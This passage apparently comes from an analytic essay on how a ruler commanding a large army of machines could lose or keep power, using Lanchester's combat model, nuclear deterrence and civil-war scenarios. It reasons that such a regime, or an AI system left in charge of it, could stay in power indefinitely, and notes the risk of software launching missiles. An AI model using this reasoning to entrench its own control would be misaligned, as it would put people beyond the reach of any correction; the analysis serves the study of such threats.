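| Foreign conquest | Open, and the likeliest ending | Closed, unless a rival can destroy the weapons first | Closed |
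| Fiscal ruin | Probably too slow to matter | Open if the regime needs imports | Closed, though it could still run short of materials |
| The machines themselves | Open, and the enemy will look for flaws | Open | Open, and the main danger left |

A ruler who loses half of his 100,000 machines through a mistake could then lose to a rival he would otherwise have beaten. In a simple model of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War, two forces of equal quality fight until one is destroyed. If the larger force has A machines and the smaller has B, the larger wins with √(A² − B²) left. Against a rival with 80,000 machines, the ruler's original 100,000 would have won, with 60,000 left. His remaining 50,000 would lose, and the rival would keep about 62,000.

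The population could make the ruler's defeat worse. If he had to leave 20,000 machines in his cities to prevent a revolt, only 30,000 could meet the invasion. The rival would then lose fewer than 6,000 machines instead of nearly 18,000. A population that could never overthrow the regime alone could therefore make it much easier for someone else to do so.

If the ruler had nuclear weapons that could survive a rival's first strike, the rival would probably not invade. The ruler would have 30,000 more machines than he needed at home, and factories that added 1,000 a month could replace his losses in just over four years. If the factories needed imported parts, rivals could try to stop production with an embargo, but the embargo would have to last until he had lost another 30,000 machines to wear and accidents.

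A ruler who lost half his force might also fear for his nuclear weapons. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that nuclear states are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are less confident that they could retaliate after an attack. The ruler might let software launch his missiles, and a false alarm could then destroy his regime.

A world government would have no foreign enemy, so the nearest equivalent to losing a foreign war would be a civil war. Suppose a regional governor seizes some of the machines and is defeated, but the ruler loses half his force in the fighting. No foreign army could exploit the loss, and no supplier could impose an embargo. The ruler would still have 50,000 machines, more than twice as many as he needed to control the population.

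His regime could even survive a repeat of the mistake. If he lost half his force a second time, before his factories had replaced any machines, he would still have 25,000. A third such loss would leave him with fewer than 20,000, and crowds might then be able to overwhelm them. If the disasters came more than about four years apart, he would have rebuilt his full force before each one. Barring a failure in the machines themselves, he could then stay in power despite such mistakes for the rest of his life, and so could any heir or AI system he left in charge.
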